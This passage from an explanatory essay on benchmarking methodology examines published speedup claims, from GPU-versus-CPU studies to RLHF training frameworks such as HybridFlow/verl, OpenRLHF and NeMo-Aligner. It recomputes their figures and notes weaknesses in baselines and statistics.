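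Several rules cover results that vary between runs. Researchers should publish confidence intervals for these results and use a sound statistical test to compare systems. A 5% difference between single runs means little if each system's speed varies by 10% from run to run. Other rules require researchers to document the whole setup, to explain why they used only part of a benchmark or machine, and, where possible, to show the highest speed the hardware could reach. Researchers should also average the underlying times or rates rather than ratios such as speedups. If those aren't available, they should use the geometric mean of the ratios, because a single very large ratio distorts it less than it does the ordinary average.

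Unlike the TPC, Hoefler and Belli could not audit or withdraw results, so their rules depend on authors and reviewers choosing to apply them. In *Benchmarking data science*, Hoefler (2022) later listed twelve fallacies from data science, each with a recommendation, and wrote that he had often seen them in practice.

### How a 114-fold speedup became fivefold

By 2010, researchers had published many claims that GPUs ran programs 10 to 1,000 times faster than ordinary processors (CPUs). *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) tested 14 kernels on an Nvidia GTX 280 GPU and a four-core Intel Core i7-960, using well-tuned code for both. The table compares five of the paper's results with earlier claims for the same kind of computation.

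| Computation | Earlier claim | CPU, tuned | GPU, tuned | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation (million lookups/s) | 114x | 85 | 426 | 5.0x |
| Option pricing (billion paths/s) | 50x | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8x |
| Sparse matrix multiplication (gigaflops) | 50x | 4.9 | 9.1 | 1.9x |
| Fourier transform (gigaflops) | 40x | 71.4 | 213 | 3.0x |
| Histogram (million pixels/s) | 40x | 1,517 | 2,583 | 1.7x |

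The fluid simulation shows how much the baseline can matter. Lee and colleagues spread the CPU program over all four cores, rearranged its data in memory and used instructions that process several numbers at once. If the GPU was equally fast in both studies, the original CPU program ran at about 1/23 of the tuned program's speed (114 ÷ 5). Part of the gap may come from the hardware, since some earlier studies had compared powerful GPUs with laptop CPUs. But the new ratio is physically plausible, unlike the old one, because both tuned programs spent most of their time waiting for memory, and the GPU's memory was four to five times as fast.

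Lee and colleagues reported that the GPU was on average 2.5 times faster than the CPU across all 14 kernels. That matches the geometric mean of their figures. The arithmetic mean is 3.6, largely because one collision-detection kernel ran about 15 times faster on the GPU. The GPU was faster on 12 of the 14 kernels.

The study came entirely from employees of Intel, which makes the CPU. Nvidia's Andy Keane objected that they had tested an old GPU instead of a current one, as TechSpot reported. This objection is fair, since the GPU dated from June 2008 and the CPU from October 2009, according to bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs*. However, Lee and colleagues left out the time spent moving data to and from the GPU, which favoured Nvidia. Keane also complained that it was unclear which codes Intel had run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel*. That objection is weaker, since the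 paper names every kernel and gives its measured speed on both chips.

Evidence also came from outside Intel. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) drew attention to a Georgia Tech study of three scientific computations by Richard Vuduc and four colleagues. They found that two quad-core CPUs could roughly match one or two GPUs when both were tuned with comparable effort.

### Clusters slower than a single thread

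A weak baseline can also hide the overhead of spreading work over many machines. *Scalability! But at what COST?* (McSherry, Isard and Murray, 2015) compared published run times for systems that analyse large graphs on clusters with those of simple programs running on one thread of a high-end laptop. One of the graphs represented 42 million Twitter users and 1.5 billion links between them. The programs computed PageRank, a measure of each user's importance, and connected components, the groups of users linked directly or through others.

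| System | Cores | PageRank, 20 rounds | Connected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 s | 1,784 s |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 s | 200 s |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 s | 251 s |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 s | 242 s |
| Laptop, simple program | 1 | 300 s | 153 s |
| Laptop, improved program | 1 | 110 s | 15 s |

To find connected components, the clusters used label propagation, in which every user repeatedly takes the smallest label among its neighbours. The method is easy to divide among machines but does far more work than necessary. The improved laptop program used union-find, an established algorithm that goes through the links once and merges groups as it finds them. It took 15 seconds, while the fastest cluster took 200 seconds. In 1991, Bailey had described researchers making the same mistake of choosing algorithms for how well they fit the hardware.

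The PageRank result is less clear-cut. The improved program ran in 110 seconds with the data in memory, but McSherry and colleagues first had to reorder the links, which took 179 seconds. The total of 289 seconds is slightly slower than GraphLab. Whether to count the reordering time depends on whether GraphLab's time includes dividing up the graph, and on whether the user will analyse the same graph more than once.

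McSherry and colleagues proposed a measure called COST, the hardware a system needs to outperform a competent single-threaded program. It corrects a flaw in scaling curves, which plot how much faster a system gets as it receives more processors. A wasteful system can have an excellent curve because the extra processors split the unnecessary work. The researchers demonstrated this with two versions of union-find on a system called Naiad, one storing its data in hash tables and the other in simple arrays. The array version had a worse-looking scaling curve but was faster at every size tested. It needed 10 cores to beat a single thread, while the hash-table version needed about 100.

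### Whether to compare against the best code or the usual code

McSherry and colleagues admitted that their comparisons were "neither perfect nor always fair". A laptop has faster individual cores than many cluster machines, and a cluster system may be a prototype meant to test one idea. It may also offer security, protection against failures or compatibility with other software. Those features are good reasons to use a slow system for some jobs, but they don't justify presenting it as fast.

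In HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*, Keane raises a more difficult objection to Intel's study, questioning whether its CPU tuning reflected how programs run in practice. If most users run untuned CPU code and will never have the time or skill to improve it, a comparison with perfectly tuned code understates what they would gain by switching. Similarly, a team that uses a training framework's default settings would want to know how a new framework compares with those settings, even if an expert could make the old one much faster.

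I think a good answer is to publish comparisons with both ordinary code and well-tuned code. The first estimates what a typical user would gain, and the second shows how much of the gain comes from the new system's design. Without the second, a team might switch frameworks when changing a few settings would have worked nearly as well. The comparison with ordinary code also needs equal tuning effort on both sides. If experts spent months tuning the new system, its speed is no more typical than that of an expertly tuned baseline.

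### Eight questions for a speed claim

The disputes over databases and supercomputers suggest eight questions to ask about any published speedup. If an answer is missing, the claim may still be true, but readers can conclude less from it.

1. Which version of the baseline did the testers run, and how well did they tune it? They should give its absolute speed as well as the ratio.
2. Did both systems do the same work? For alignment training, this includes the method, the models, and the lengths of prompts and responses. The fastest system in Gray's DebitCredit table had skipped the required transaction log.
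3. Did both systems use the same numerical precision? If not, the testers should show that the lower precision was good enough.
4. At what scale did they measure the speedup? A result from a small model or a few GPUs may not hold for larger ones, just as the speed of Gray's laptop depended on a small database.
5. How much did the results vary between runs? Snowflake published the better of two runs, which says little about a typical one.
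6. Does the speedup apply to the whole run or only part of it? The time should include data transfers, preparation and any other work the user has to wait for.
7. Did both systems reach the same quality? For a training framework, this means comparing the trained models' scores as well as the time per step.
8. Who ran the test, and can anyone else repeat it? Developers know their own system best and have a reason to want it to win, so published code and settings matter most when they also ran the baseline.

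## HybridFlow's claim of a 1.53 to 20.57 times speedup

*HybridFlow*, the paper behind verl, is a good test case for these questions. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance released it in 2024 and presented it at EuroSys, a computer systems conference, in spring 2025. *HybridFlow* reports 1.53 to 20.57 times the throughput of rival frameworks. Its code became verl, now an open-source project that a wider community maintains. All the frameworks in the comparison have changed since, so the figures are a poor guide to choosing one today.

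### One controller for the method, many for the arithmetic

An alignment method has only a few steps (generating, scoring and updating), but each model in it runs on many GPUs. Earlier frameworks gave every GPU its own control program, which handled both that GPU's computation and the exchange of data with other models. This wasted little time, but anyone who changed one step of the method also had to edit the code of every model that depended on it. A single central program is easier to change, but a large language model can involve billions of operations, and sending out each one centrally takes too long.

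Sheng and colleagues combined the two designs in HybridFlow. One central program runs the recipe and issues a few large commands, such as generating a batch of responses. The GPUs that hold the relevant model coordinate the details among themselves. The framework also converts data between models that are split across GPUs differently, and the data travel directly from GPU to GPU. A user can turn PPO into ReMax by adding a second generation call and deleting the lines for the value model.

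The evidence that HybridFlow makes it easier to try a new method is mostly its short code examples. The speedup figures do not measure that benefit.

### Regrouping the policy between training and generation

The second idea is meant to increase speed. Training needs so much memory that it usually works best with the policy split into many parts. Generation often works better with fewer parts and a larger number of complete copies, each answering its own prompts. A framework that uses both layouts has to rearrange the policy at every step.

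Take a policy of 7 billion parameters, which occupies 14 GB in 16-bit form, on 16 GPUs. During training each GPU holds one-eighth of it, or 1.75 GB. For generation each GPU needs half, or 7 GB. DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's framework, first collects the whole policy on every GPU, so each one receives

15/16 × 14 GB ≈ 13.1 GB.

HybridFlow arranges the groups so that the eighth a GPU already holds always lies inside the half it will need. The GPU then fetches only the missing part:

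7 − 1.75 = 5.25 GB.

It also never has to store the full 14 GB. In the paper's measurements, HybridFlow cut the time for this switch by 55.2% on average, or 11.7 seconds. The largest saving was 78.2 seconds, with 70-billion-parameter models.

Sheng and colleagues also tested how much the regrouping speeds up generation itself. On 16 GPUs, splitting a 7-billion-parameter policy into two parts instead of eight reduced generation time by 60.3%. For a 13-billion-parameter policy, using four parts instead of eight reduced it by 36.4%. Because these tests change one setting within one framework, they are better evidence for the design than any comparison with another framework. The effects are also more modest than the 20.57 times maximum, since a 60.3% reduction makes generation about 2.5 times as fast.

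### The test

The test cluster had 16 machines with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, 128 in total. Sheng and colleagues ran PPO, ReMax and Safe RLHF with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the main comparison, all the models in a run were the same size. As described earlier, the batch had 1,024-token prompts and responses, and five iterations were timed. The baselines were DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0, OpenRLHF 0.2.5 and Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0.

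Sheng and colleagues forced all responses to be the same length, whereas in ordinary use some end early. Suppose a GPU generates four responses together, of 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens. A simple generator runs the whole batch for 1,000 steps, so only 2,200 of the 4,000 token slots produce useful tokens. Continuous batching avoids much of this waste by starting the next prompt when a response ends. HybridFlow generates with vLLM, which has this feature. The researchers equalised the lengths because some baselines might lack it, and in this respect the rule favours the baselines.

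Using equal response lengths also removes a delay that every framework in the test would face in practice, when GPUs that finish early wait for the longest response. In *NeMo-Aligner*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe giving those GPUs extra prompts. They saw no meaningful gain at a batch size of 128, but expected one on larger jobs. A test with equal lengths can't show whether such a feature works.

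The choice of 1,024 tokens also matters because longer responses make generation a larger part of each step, which penalises the slowest framework at generation, in this comparison NeMo-Aligner. In the first steps of Shen and colleagues' own run with a 70-billion-parameter policy, responses averaged 351 tokens.

### What the range contains

The range of 1.53 to 20.57 combines results for three methods, three competing systems, and several model and cluster sizes. The PPO results are easier to interpret when separated by competing system.

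| Baseline | Average PPO speedup | Largest PPO speedup |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | 3.25x | 5.93x |
| DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | 3.67x | 7.84x |
| NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 12.52x | 20.57x |

Without NeMo-Aligner in the comparison, HybridFlow's largest PPO speedup would have been 7.84 times. A team already using OpenRLHF would have found the average speedup over OpenRLHF, 3.25 times, more useful, and the speedup at its own scale more useful still.

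The low end of the range, 1.53 times, is HybridFlow's speedup over OpenRLHF when running ReMax with 7-billion-parameter models on all 128 GPUs. With PPO, the speedup in the same setting was 1.68 times. HybridFlow's lead probably shrank at this scale because OpenRLHF's layout suits big clusters. OpenRLHF puts each model on its own GPUs, so some GPUs are idle while others work. HybridFlow can place PPO's four models in any of 15 ways. In a separate test of placements, sharing all the GPUs was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs, but OpenRLHF's layout was fastest for 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs.

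Even the 1.53 figure is slightly uncertain. Sheng and colleagues write that existing frameworks supported only PPO, so someone presumably had to add ReMax to OpenRLHF for the test. Their description of the setup does not cover that code, and an inefficient implementation would have raised HybridFlow's measured speedup.

If cost falls in proportion to time, a team that switched from OpenRLHF to HybridFlow in this setting would have made PPO only about 10% cheaper relative to ReMax (1.68 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 1.10). Both methods sped up by similar amounts, so the switch would have given the team little new reason to prefer one over the other.

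### Why a missing cache cannot explain 20.57

Sheng and colleagues attribute NeMo-Aligner's slowness mainly to generation, which they report took up to 81.2% of its iteration time. They say generation was slow because NeMo-Aligner's generator lacked a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

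That percentage sets a limit. If generation had taken no time at all, NeMo-Aligner would have become at most

1 ÷ (1 − 0.812) ≈ 5.3 times faster.

NVIDIA's *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL* applies the same reasoning to a newer technique, noting that the other stages cap the total gain from faster rollouts. In HybridFlow's comparison with NeMo-Aligner, both the largest speedup and the average of 12.52 times are well above the cap.

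At a speedup of 20.57, HybridFlow finishes an iteration in 4.9 seconds for every 100 that NeMo-Aligner takes. NeMo-Aligner uses at least 18.8 of those 100 seconds for work other than generation, so HybridFlow must have done that other work at least 3.9 times as fast, even if its own generation took no time. A cache would not have sped up that work, because scoring and training process each finished text all at once.

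A rough count of the arithmetic makes the explanation look weaker still. Without any cache, a generator reprocesses the prompt and the response so far for each of 1,024 new tokens. That is an average of about 1,536 tokens each time, or 1.57 million in total. The rest of the PPO step is far smaller. Three models each make one scoring pass over the 2,048-token text, and two models train on it, at about three times the cost of a scoring pass. This comes to

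(3 + 2 × 3) × 2,048 ≈ 18,400 tokens' worth of work.

Generation should then have taken around 99% of the time, but it took at most 81.2%. Either NeMo-Aligner kept some kind of cache, or its other stages ran very inefficiently on this cluster. Shen and colleagues instead write that code built for training performs very poorly when a framework reuses it for generation, and they do not mention a missing cache.

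Their own measurements also suggest that the other stages were slow in Sheng and colleagues' test. In a run with 70-billion-parameter models on 96 newer H100 GPUs, a step took 53.7 seconds, of which 35.8 went to generation. Without the fast generation engine, the step took 372.2 seconds. If the other 17.9 seconds stayed the same, generation took about 95% of that longer step. The comparison is loose because the hardware, batch size and response lengths all differed from the HybridFlow test. But generation took a smaller share of the step in the HybridFlow test, even though the longer responses there should have made its share larger.

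I would not conclude that Sheng and colleagues deliberately handicapped NeMo-Aligner. Part of the remaining gap may come from its layout, which divides the GPUs into two groups, from slower connections between machines, or from unsuitable settings. The setup section gives each baseline's version but not how the testers divided its models among GPUs or how hard they tried to tune it.

### When NeMo-Aligner gained fast generation

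Nvidia was already fixing the slow generator in spring 2024. A code change dated May 3 added NVIDIA's guide *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2024), which says that generation can take up to 90% of training time without optimisation. Nvidia's remedy was TensorRT-LLM, its software for running language models quickly. In Shen and colleagues' tests, each step took 6.93 times as long without it.

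NVIDIA's release notes list this support for PPO under version 0.4.0, dated September 23, 2024. *HybridFlow* appeared online the same month. Its tests must have been run earlier, so the paper can't be faulted for missing that release. But by the time it was presented in 2025, the 20.57 times speedup was over a generator that NVIDIA had replaced.

Using a newer version would not have guaranteed a fair test either. Users of version 0.4.0 had to turn on the fast engine in the settings, and a separate option regrouped the policy for generation. In Shen and colleagues' tests, leaving out only the regrouping made a step take 3.87 times as long. A tester who installed the right version but missed these two options could still have reported a very large speedup.

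NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining NeMo-Aligner in May 2025, recommended its successor, NeMo RL, and archived the code that November. HybridFlow's 20.57 times figure is therefore a speedup over an old version of a product that is now discontinued.

### Rivals left out because of an earlier comparison

Sheng and colleagues did not test trlX, HuggingFace DDP or Colossal-Chat. They called these frameworks less representative and slower than the baselines they chose, citing Microsoft's 2023 paper on DeepSpeed-Chat, which supports only part of that claim.

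*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) compared its framework with Colossal-AI and HuggingFace DDP. It did not test or mention trlX. It also did not test OpenRLHF or NeMo-Aligner, so its results cannot show that anything was slower than either of these.

On a server with eight GPUs, DeepSpeed-Chat was 6 to 19 times as fast as Colossal-AI and 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as HuggingFace DDP. The paper's overview summarizes these results as "over 15x faster than existing systems", although the speedup over HuggingFace DDP was at most 10.5 times.

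At the lower end of that range, HuggingFace DDP was only 1.4 times slower than DeepSpeed-Chat. HybridFlow's average speedups suggest that NeMo-Aligner was roughly 3.4 times slower (12.52 ÷ 3.67), so Sheng and colleagues may have excluded a framework that was faster, at some sizes, than one they included. A better reason than speed for leaving out HuggingFace DDP is that it keeps a full copy of the model on every GPU and runs out of memory with large models.

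The 2023 test also used a much lighter workload, with 256-token prompts and responses and a 350-million-parameter reward model. PPO's value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so it was probably small too. By the 16-byte rule, a PPO run with a 13-billion-parameter policy would then need about 240 GB before activations, compared with 468 GB when all four models are the same size, as in HybridFlow's test. All the frameworks ran the same small models, so the ratios may be fair for that workload, but they are weak evidence about a heavier one.

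In a footnote headed "Very Important Details", Yao and colleagues disclosed this setup and urged readers to check it before comparing costs. But the footnote lists 131,900 prompts of 256 tokens as 67.5 million tokens, when the product is 33.8 million. With the responses, the total would be 67.5 million instead of the stated 135 million. Anyone who used the footnote to calculate tokens per second could be off by a factor of two.

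HPC-AI Tech's *Replicate ChatGPT Training Quickly and Affordable with Open Source Colossal-AI* had claimed that the company's framework, Colossal-AI, trained 7.73 times faster than plain PyTorch on a single server. In Microsoft's tests, however, HuggingFace DDP, which also runs on plain PyTorch, generally outperformed Colossal-AI. Each company's test put its own product first, and the two disagreed on whether Colossal-AI outperformed PyTorch. Different models and versions may explain some of the disagreement. HPC-AI Tech wrote that PyTorch could start only small models of 774 million parameters, while Microsoft ran it with a policy of 1.3 billion, perhaps helped by the small reward model.

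The project's page, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Colossal-AI*, also advertises PPO training "up to 10 times faster", but the text gives no baseline. The claim therefore doesn't rebut Microsoft's figures, since readers can't tell what the training was compared with. A direct test of Colossal-Chat by Sheng and colleagues would have been more useful than a citation. Still, if the omitted frameworks really were slower, leaving them out did not inflate the headline speedup, because including them could only have raised the top of the range.

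### How the paper does on the eight questions

*HybridFlow* discloses more than many of the papers that Hoefler and Belli surveyed. It names the hardware, software versions and dataset, and its code is public. It plots throughput as well as speedups, so readers can see each baseline's absolute speed. The headline range also includes its smallest speedup.

The choice of scales is another strength. The researchers tested HybridFlow on as few GPUs as could hold the models and on up to 128, and reported that it kept only 66.8% of ideal scaling on average. At that rate, 16 times as many GPUs would give about 10.7 times the throughput. The researchers timed full iterations, including the switch between training and generation, so they avoided Bailey's trick of presenting the fastest part as the whole. They also specified the numerical precision.

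HybridFlow reports averages over five iterations but gives no measure of spread alongside its headline speedups. Shen and colleagues also averaged five steps but published standard deviations, such as 2.2 seconds for the step that averaged 53.7 seconds. Random variation of that size could not produce a 12-fold gap, but it would matter more for a close result.

The tests also did not measure the quality of the trained models. The fixed-length responses were unsuited to checking it, because a policy that must always generate exactly 1,024 tokens cannot learn when to stop.

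## OpenRLHF, verl and published comparisons that disagree

In Sheng and colleagues' 2024 tests, HybridFlow, which became verl, ran PPO on average more than three times as fast as OpenRLHF. A year later, OpenRLHF's developers compared newer versions and reported speedups of 1.22 to 1.68 times over verl (Hu, Wu and colleagues, *OpenRLHF*, 2025). Several other groups have since timed the same frameworks, usually to show that a new system is faster. The results matter to many teams, since verl, OpenRLHF and Hugging Face's TRL each had more than 10,000 GitHub stars in October 2026, according to *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026).

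### An average higher than every number in it

Hu and colleagues ran OpenRLHF 0.8.5 and verl 0.4.0 on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. They trained reasoning models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and limited responses to between 1K and 8K tokens. The alignment method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with automatically checkable rewards.

The paper gives the average time per step for each combination. Dividing verl's time by OpenRLHF's gives these speedups:

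| Model | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | Published average | Recomputed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| 7B | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.18 |
| 14B | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.39 |

Hu and colleagues describe their averages as geometric means, but the numbers don't match. For the 14B model the geometric mean is

(1.118 × 1.457 × 1.488 × 1.555)^(1/4) ≈ 1.39.

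The published average of 1.68 is higher than all four of the speedups it summarises, which is impossible for any kind of average. Misprinted step times could also explain the mismatch, but the paper's text repeats the times for two of the combinations and gives a ratio of 1.56 for both, which agrees with the table. The averages are therefore more likely to be wrong.

OpenRLHF was still faster in all twelve combinations, but its lead with the 7B model at 8K tokens was under 3%, and the paper doesn't report how much step times varied. Hu and colleagues also write that the advantage grows with response length. This is true with the 14B model, but with the 7B model OpenRLHF's lead was smallest at the longest limit.

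The OpenRLHF paper's explanation for the speedup doesn't work either. The paper credits OpenRLHF's algorithmic design, including DAPO, but verl ran DAPO too. Its limitations section concedes that OpenRLHF may not match the peak performance of specialised industrial frameworks, and elsewhere the paper counts verl as one of these.

### Whether a batch size of one favoured OpenRLHF

To reduce the risk of running out of memory, Hu and colleagues set the local batch size to 1, so each GPU trained on one response at a time. The risk was low with the smaller models. By the 16-byte rule, the 1.5B policy takes 24 GB, or 3 GB on each of eight GPUs, and even the 14B policy takes only 28 GB on each. Each GPU had 140 GB, although activations and the generation engine also need some of that.

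Processing short responses one at a time can leave much of a GPU idle. verl's dynamic batching feature packs responses together up to a token limit. RLinf's *Comparison with VeRL* (2025), a documentation page for a rival framework, sets this limit at 30,000 tokens per GPU. At Hu and colleagues' shortest setting, a prompt and response total at most 2,048 tokens, so at least 14 pairs would fit. But the RLinf page's script turns dynamic batching on and still sets the batch size to 1, so a batch size of 1 does not by itself show that Hu and colleagues left the feature off. OpenRLHF also has dynamic batching, and turning it off in both frameworks could have slowed both.

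The batch size affects scoring and training but not generation, which limits how much it could have changed the result. Hu and colleagues write that generation often takes over 90% of a run. If it took 90% here, removing all of verl's other work would have made verl 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as fast. That would reverse the ranking in four of the twelve combinations, but it would fall far short where OpenRLHF led by 50%. With responses of at most 1K tokens, generation probably took a smaller share, so the batch size could have mattered more.

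OpenRLHF was faster in the test, where both frameworks used the same settings, but this does not show which would be faster if an expert tuned each one.

### A test on smaller GPUs

In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found verl about twice as fast as OpenRLHF. Their system, also called RLHFSpec, adds speculative decoding to verl, so that a small model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them all at once. They compared it with ordinary verl and OpenRLHF on eight Nvidia L40S GPUs, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The prompts came from either real chatbot conversations or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

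| Part of the run | RLHFSpec over OpenRLHF | RLHFSpec over verl | Implied speedup of verl over OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, chat prompts | 2.52x | 2.16x | 1.17x |
| Generation, mathematics | 2.65x | 2.32x | 1.14x |
| Whole run, chat prompts | 3.01x | 1.50x | 2.01x |
| Whole run, mathematics | 2.97x | 1.43x | 2.08x |

The last column is approximate, because Wang and colleagues report the largest speedup over each rival and the two maxima may come from different settings. Still, verl was only slightly faster at generation, so most of its lead must come from the rest of the step. If verl spends 68 of every 100 seconds on generation, close to the share Wang and colleagues measured, OpenRLHF would need about 78 seconds for generation and 200 in total. That leaves 122 seconds for scoring and training, nearly four times verl's 32.

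Wang and colleagues say OpenRLHF took much longer because it could not offload model parameters, which means moving a model to the computer's main memory while it is not in use. It therefore had to keep several sets of parameters on the GPUs and train in smaller batches. This is plausible on L40S cards, which have 48 GB each, or 384 GB in total. The workflow they describe has PPO's usual four models, which at 8 billion parameters each would take 288 GB by the 16-byte rule, before activations or the cache for generation.

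Hu and colleagues had 1,120 GB of GPU memory and only one model to train, so any weakness in OpenRLHF's memory management would have been much less visible in their test. Both results could therefore be right. Wang and colleagues give the exact version of verl they used but not the version of OpenRLHF, which makes their explanation harder to check. They also built their own system on verl and presumably knew it better than OpenRLHF.

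### An OpenRLHF contributor finds verl faster

Songlin Jiang, one of OpenRLHF's authors, is also the first author of *Nereus* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper in which OpenRLHF performs poorly. *Nereus* presents a system that changes how a run divides its models among GPUs as conditions change, for example when responses get longer. The team wanted its own system to perform best, but Jiang had no obvious reason to make OpenRLHF look slower than verl.

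The testing was also more careful than in most of these papers. For each number of GPUs, Jiang and colleagues tried a range of memory and parallelism settings for each baseline and kept the fastest. On a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs, they ran PPO with 8-billion-parameter models, using a version of Nereus built on verl. Nereus was at most 1.47 times as fast as verl and at least 2.14 times as fast as OpenRLHF. verl must then have been at least

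2.14 ÷ 1.47 ≈ 1.46

times as fast as OpenRLHF at every size where they tested both. The gap was often larger, since Nereus's speedup over OpenRLHF reached 7.27 on 64 GPUs.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether Nereus trained as well as verl. Both reached a reward of 0.90 at step 32, which took Nereus 0.56 hours and verl 0.65. Nereus was therefore 1.16 times as fast to the same reward, a comparison that few framework papers provide. The comparison covers only 50 steps and leaves out OpenRLHF.

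Even with a tuned baseline, a measured speedup can depend on which training steps are timed. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) also tuned verl for every setting and reported verl's best result, but it timed only steps in which at least one response hit the maximum length. The paper's technique targets the delay caused by unusually long responses, so it should help most in those steps.

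### RLinf's two results against verl

RLinf's developers published two comparisons with verl 0.5 within about two months, and they give different impressions. The August 2025 documentation page compared the frameworks using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs and concluded that they were comparable. RLinf's steps took 4.74% less time, but its throughput was 0.87% lower.

Even the shorter step time seems to come from a difference in what the developers counted. A note on the page says RLinf's times leave out the reference model's pass over the rollouts.

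| Seconds per step | RLinf | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 266.08 | 260.92 |
| Scoring by the policy | 17.78 | 17.51 |
| Training | 61.12 | 66.53 |
| Sum of these | 344.98 | 344.96 |
| Reported step time | 346.33 | 363.55 |

The three listed stages take the same time in verl and RLinf to within 0.02 seconds. verl's step also includes 18.6 seconds that the table does not itemise. A pass by the reference model should take about that long, since the policy's own scoring pass takes 17.5 seconds. Counting such a pass for RLinf as well would eliminate its lead.

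The September paper, *RLinf* (2025), reports speedups of 1.10 to 1.58 times over verl on up to 256 H100s, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. It attributes verl's slowness to its scoring pass and to high memory use, which left less room for the generation cache. Neither problem appears in the August figures, where verl scored and generated slightly faster than RLinf. Both problems may get worse at larger scale, and RLinf may also have improved in the meantime.

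Another possible reason is the layout. In August, RLinf's developers ran both frameworks with all stages sharing all GPUs because, they wrote, verl supported no other layout. In the paper, RLinf could also give generation its own GPUs, which made it 1.17 to 1.21 times faster in one test. But *History Rhymes* (2025), a paper on a system built from verl's code, reports running an earlier version of verl, 0.4.1, with separate GPUs for generation, and describes this layout as natively supported. If that is correct, RLinf's developers did not test verl in its fastest available layout.

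The paper also reports good benchmark scores for models trained with RLinf. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.84 on three tests, up from 26.89 before training. But the paper compares finished models from different projects, so the scores don't show whether verl would have trained an equally good model from the same data.

### TRL's slower times

Hu and colleagues also timed TRL. With GRPO on GSM8K, OpenRLHF finished one pass through the data in 1,657 seconds and TRL in 5,189, making OpenRLHF 3.1 times as fast. In a separate PPO test on 1,024 prompts, OpenRLHF was 3.6 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. The gap was much smaller in Sheng and colleagues' tests. HybridFlow was on average 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF, which implies that OpenRLHF was only about 1.13 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. Hu and colleagues credit vLLM, a fast generation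 engine, for much of their speedup.

A team at Meta, which had no framework of its own in the comparison, also found TRL slow. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, needed to train models that detect policy violations and tested TRL and verl to decide which to use. verl was 2.0 to 2.5 times as fast. It processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU on one of Meta's internal tasks, against 1,854 for TRL, and 1,500 against 730 on GSM8K.

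Database buyers rarely saw tests like this one, because licences often forbade customers to publish them. The comparison would be more useful if Liu and colleagues' account of it included the versions, the hardware, and whether TRL generated text with vLLM, which is optional. NeMo-Aligner's case showed that leaving a fast generation engine switched off can make a framework look several times slower than it needs to be.

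The two GSM8K results are not enough to conclude that OpenRLHF is 1.5 times as fast as verl (3.1 ÷ 2.05). Liu and colleagues used a model that also processes images, and nothing indicates that the two groups ran the same version of TRL on similar machines.

### Rankings passed on by citation

Some researchers rely on an old ranking instead of running a new test. *StreamRL* (2025) leaves out OpenRLHF and Nvidia's framework on the grounds that Sheng and colleagues had found them slower than verl. *MindSpeed RL* (2025), which describes a framework for Huawei's Ascend processors, tests OpenRLHF but excludes four other frameworks, including trlX, as less representative and slower. It cites Sheng and colleagues and the DeepSpeed-Chat paper for this, repeating the claim that trlX is slower, which neither group had tested.

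StreamRL was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as verl when it trained synchronously, but its developers acknowledge that part of this speedup comes from faster underlying software. They therefore also compared it with an in-house framework that used the same software, and the speedup fell to between 1.06 and 1.41 times. This lower range is a better estimate of what their design contributes.

MindSpeed RL's developers tuned the settings of every framework and report that theirs ran 1.42 to 3.97 times as fast as verl and OpenRLHF on 16 processors. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 1,000 iterations with MindSpeed RL and again with verl. The MindSpeed RL model scored 85.0 on a mathematics test and the verl model 83.2, so the faster system showed no loss of quality. But the quality check used responses of up to 2K tokens, while the speed test used 8K.

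### Which rankings hold up with another tester

The table lists the main comparisons. A dash means that the description of the test does not give the detail.

| Tester | Result | Versions | Hardware | Workload | Quality of trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Own system won | OpenRLHF 0.2.5 and others | Up to 128 A100s | PPO, ReMax and Safe RLHF, 7B to 70B | Not reported |
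| Hu and colleagues | Own system beat verl | OpenRLHF 0.8.5, verl 0.4.0 | 8 H200s | DAPO, 1.5B to 14B | Not reported |
| Hu and colleagues | Own system beat TRL | — | — | GRPO, GSM8K | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Own system won; verl beat OpenRLHF | verl at a stated commit, OpenRLHF — | 8 L40S | Four-model RLHF, 8B | Not reported |
| RLinf, documentation | Near tie with verl | verl 0.5.0 | 8 H100s | Mathematics, 1.5B | Not reported |
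| *RLinf*, paper | Own system beat verl | verl 0.5 | Up to 256 H100s | GRPO, 1.5B to 32B | Own models only |
| *MindSpeed RL* | Own system won | — | 16 Ascend processors | GRPO, 7B to 32B | Similar to verl's |
| Liu and colleagues | verl beat TRL; no system of their own | — | — | GRPO, 7B | Not compared |
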